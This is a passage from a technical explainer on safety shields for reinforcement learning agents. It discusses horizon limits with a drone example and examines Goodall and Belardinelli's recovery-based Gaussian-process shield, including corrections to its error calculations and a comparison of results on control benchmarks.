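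The number of joint positions still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. With four other vehicles, there are up to 221⁵, or about 5 · 10¹¹, joint positions within the same ten steps. A longer horizon h also adds positions, and if the state includes history, such as the path of a long trailer, the number of states can grow exponentially with h. The computing time therefore varies from decision to decision. If the result may arrive late, the system needs a safe way to wait for it. A warehouse robot usually has one, but an aircraft does not.

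This approach saves memory and preparation but weakens the guarantee, because the shield cannot detect a danger beyond its horizon. For example, a drone that uses one unit of charge per step, fails at zero, and hovers 12 steps from its charger has to turn back while it still has 13 units. A shield with a ten-step horizon detects no risk in hovering at 12 or 11 units. At 10 units it detects that every action leads to failure, but by then the drone can no longer reach the charger.

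### Recovery to a known safe set

A short lookahead can support a long guarantee if every predicted run has to end somewhere safe. The drone's shield would then allow hovering only if the drone could still return to the charger afterwards. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use this idea for continuous states and actions with unknown dynamics. They assume that the designer already has a simple backup controller and a set in which this controller keeps the system despite noise and bounded disturbances. For each action that the agent proposes, the shield does the following:

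1. Predict the next state under the proposed action with a Gaussian process trained on past data.
2. Predict up to N further states under the backup controller, each as a normal distribution with a mean and a covariance.
3. Draw an ellipsoid around each mean, large enough to contain the state with high probability.
4. Allow the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the backup controller's set. Otherwise, execute the backup action.

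If each check has an error probability of at most ε_t, the error probabilities over a run of T steps add up to at most Tε_t. The agent can be any neural network, since the argument depends only on the backup controller.

The checks need no grid over the state space, and the time for each grows roughly in proportion to N. Simulating the recovery instead would take K runs per check, with

K ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε_t)) + 1

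where δ is the accepted probability that the check is misleading. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate about 46,000 runs for ε_t = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.01, but the formula gives about 460,000. Their figure matches ε_t = 10⁻⁴. So do the safety levels they list, such as 0.98 for a cart-pole run of 200 steps.

An exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so the method uses an approximation based on a smaller set of representative points. The designer also has to compute the backup controller's set in advance. Methods based on Hamilton–Jacobi equations can do this for general nonlinear systems, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Goodall and Belardinelli limit themselves to simple controllers, mainly linear ones, for which there are methods that require less computation.

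The checks are fast because they rely on approximations. The shield treats the state several steps ahead as normally distributed, which it generally is not. The proof assumes that the resulting error is negligible and that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The second assumption fails early in training, and some accidents occurred in the experiments before the model had enough data.

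The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated probability. Their radius is z standard deviations, where a one-dimensional normal variable exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations with probability ε_t. With 11 variables and ε_t = 10⁻⁴, such an ellipsoid contains the state only about 76 per cent of the time. If the ellipsoid fits inside a region with flat sides, the state crosses any given side with probability at most ε_t, but these probabilities add up over all sides and predicted steps. With eight sides and 20 steps, the total can reach 160ε_t per check. Dividing ε_t by 160 would correct this and increase z only from about 3.7 to 4.85, so a corrected shield need not be much stricter.

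Goodall and Belardinelli compare their shield with dynamic model predictive shielding, another recovery method, and with constrained policy optimization, which has no shield. The table shows average returns over five training runs for some of their tasks. Neither shield had any unsafe runs at the end of training.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | Constrained policy optimization | Safe runs under constrained policy optimization |
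|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stay upright | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Cart-pole, reach a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Navigation around a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

The comparison was uneven because dynamic model predictive shielding was given the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances, while constrained policy optimization was given neither a model nor a backup controller. With only five runs, the difference between the two shields in the second cart-pole task (30.7 against 65.1) may be due to chance. Constrained policy optimization scored far higher than either shield in that task but had unsafe runs.

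Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and 3 controls, is the largest system in these tests. A grid with 100 cells per variable would have 10²² cells. The shield used a recovery horizon of 100 steps and replaced the learned policy's action at all 1,000 steps of a run. The return of 1,000 is the full bonus for staying upright, so the backup controller kept the robot standing throughout. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method's performance depends on the backup controller and the size of its safe set, and that verifying large enough sets for such systems remains an open problem.
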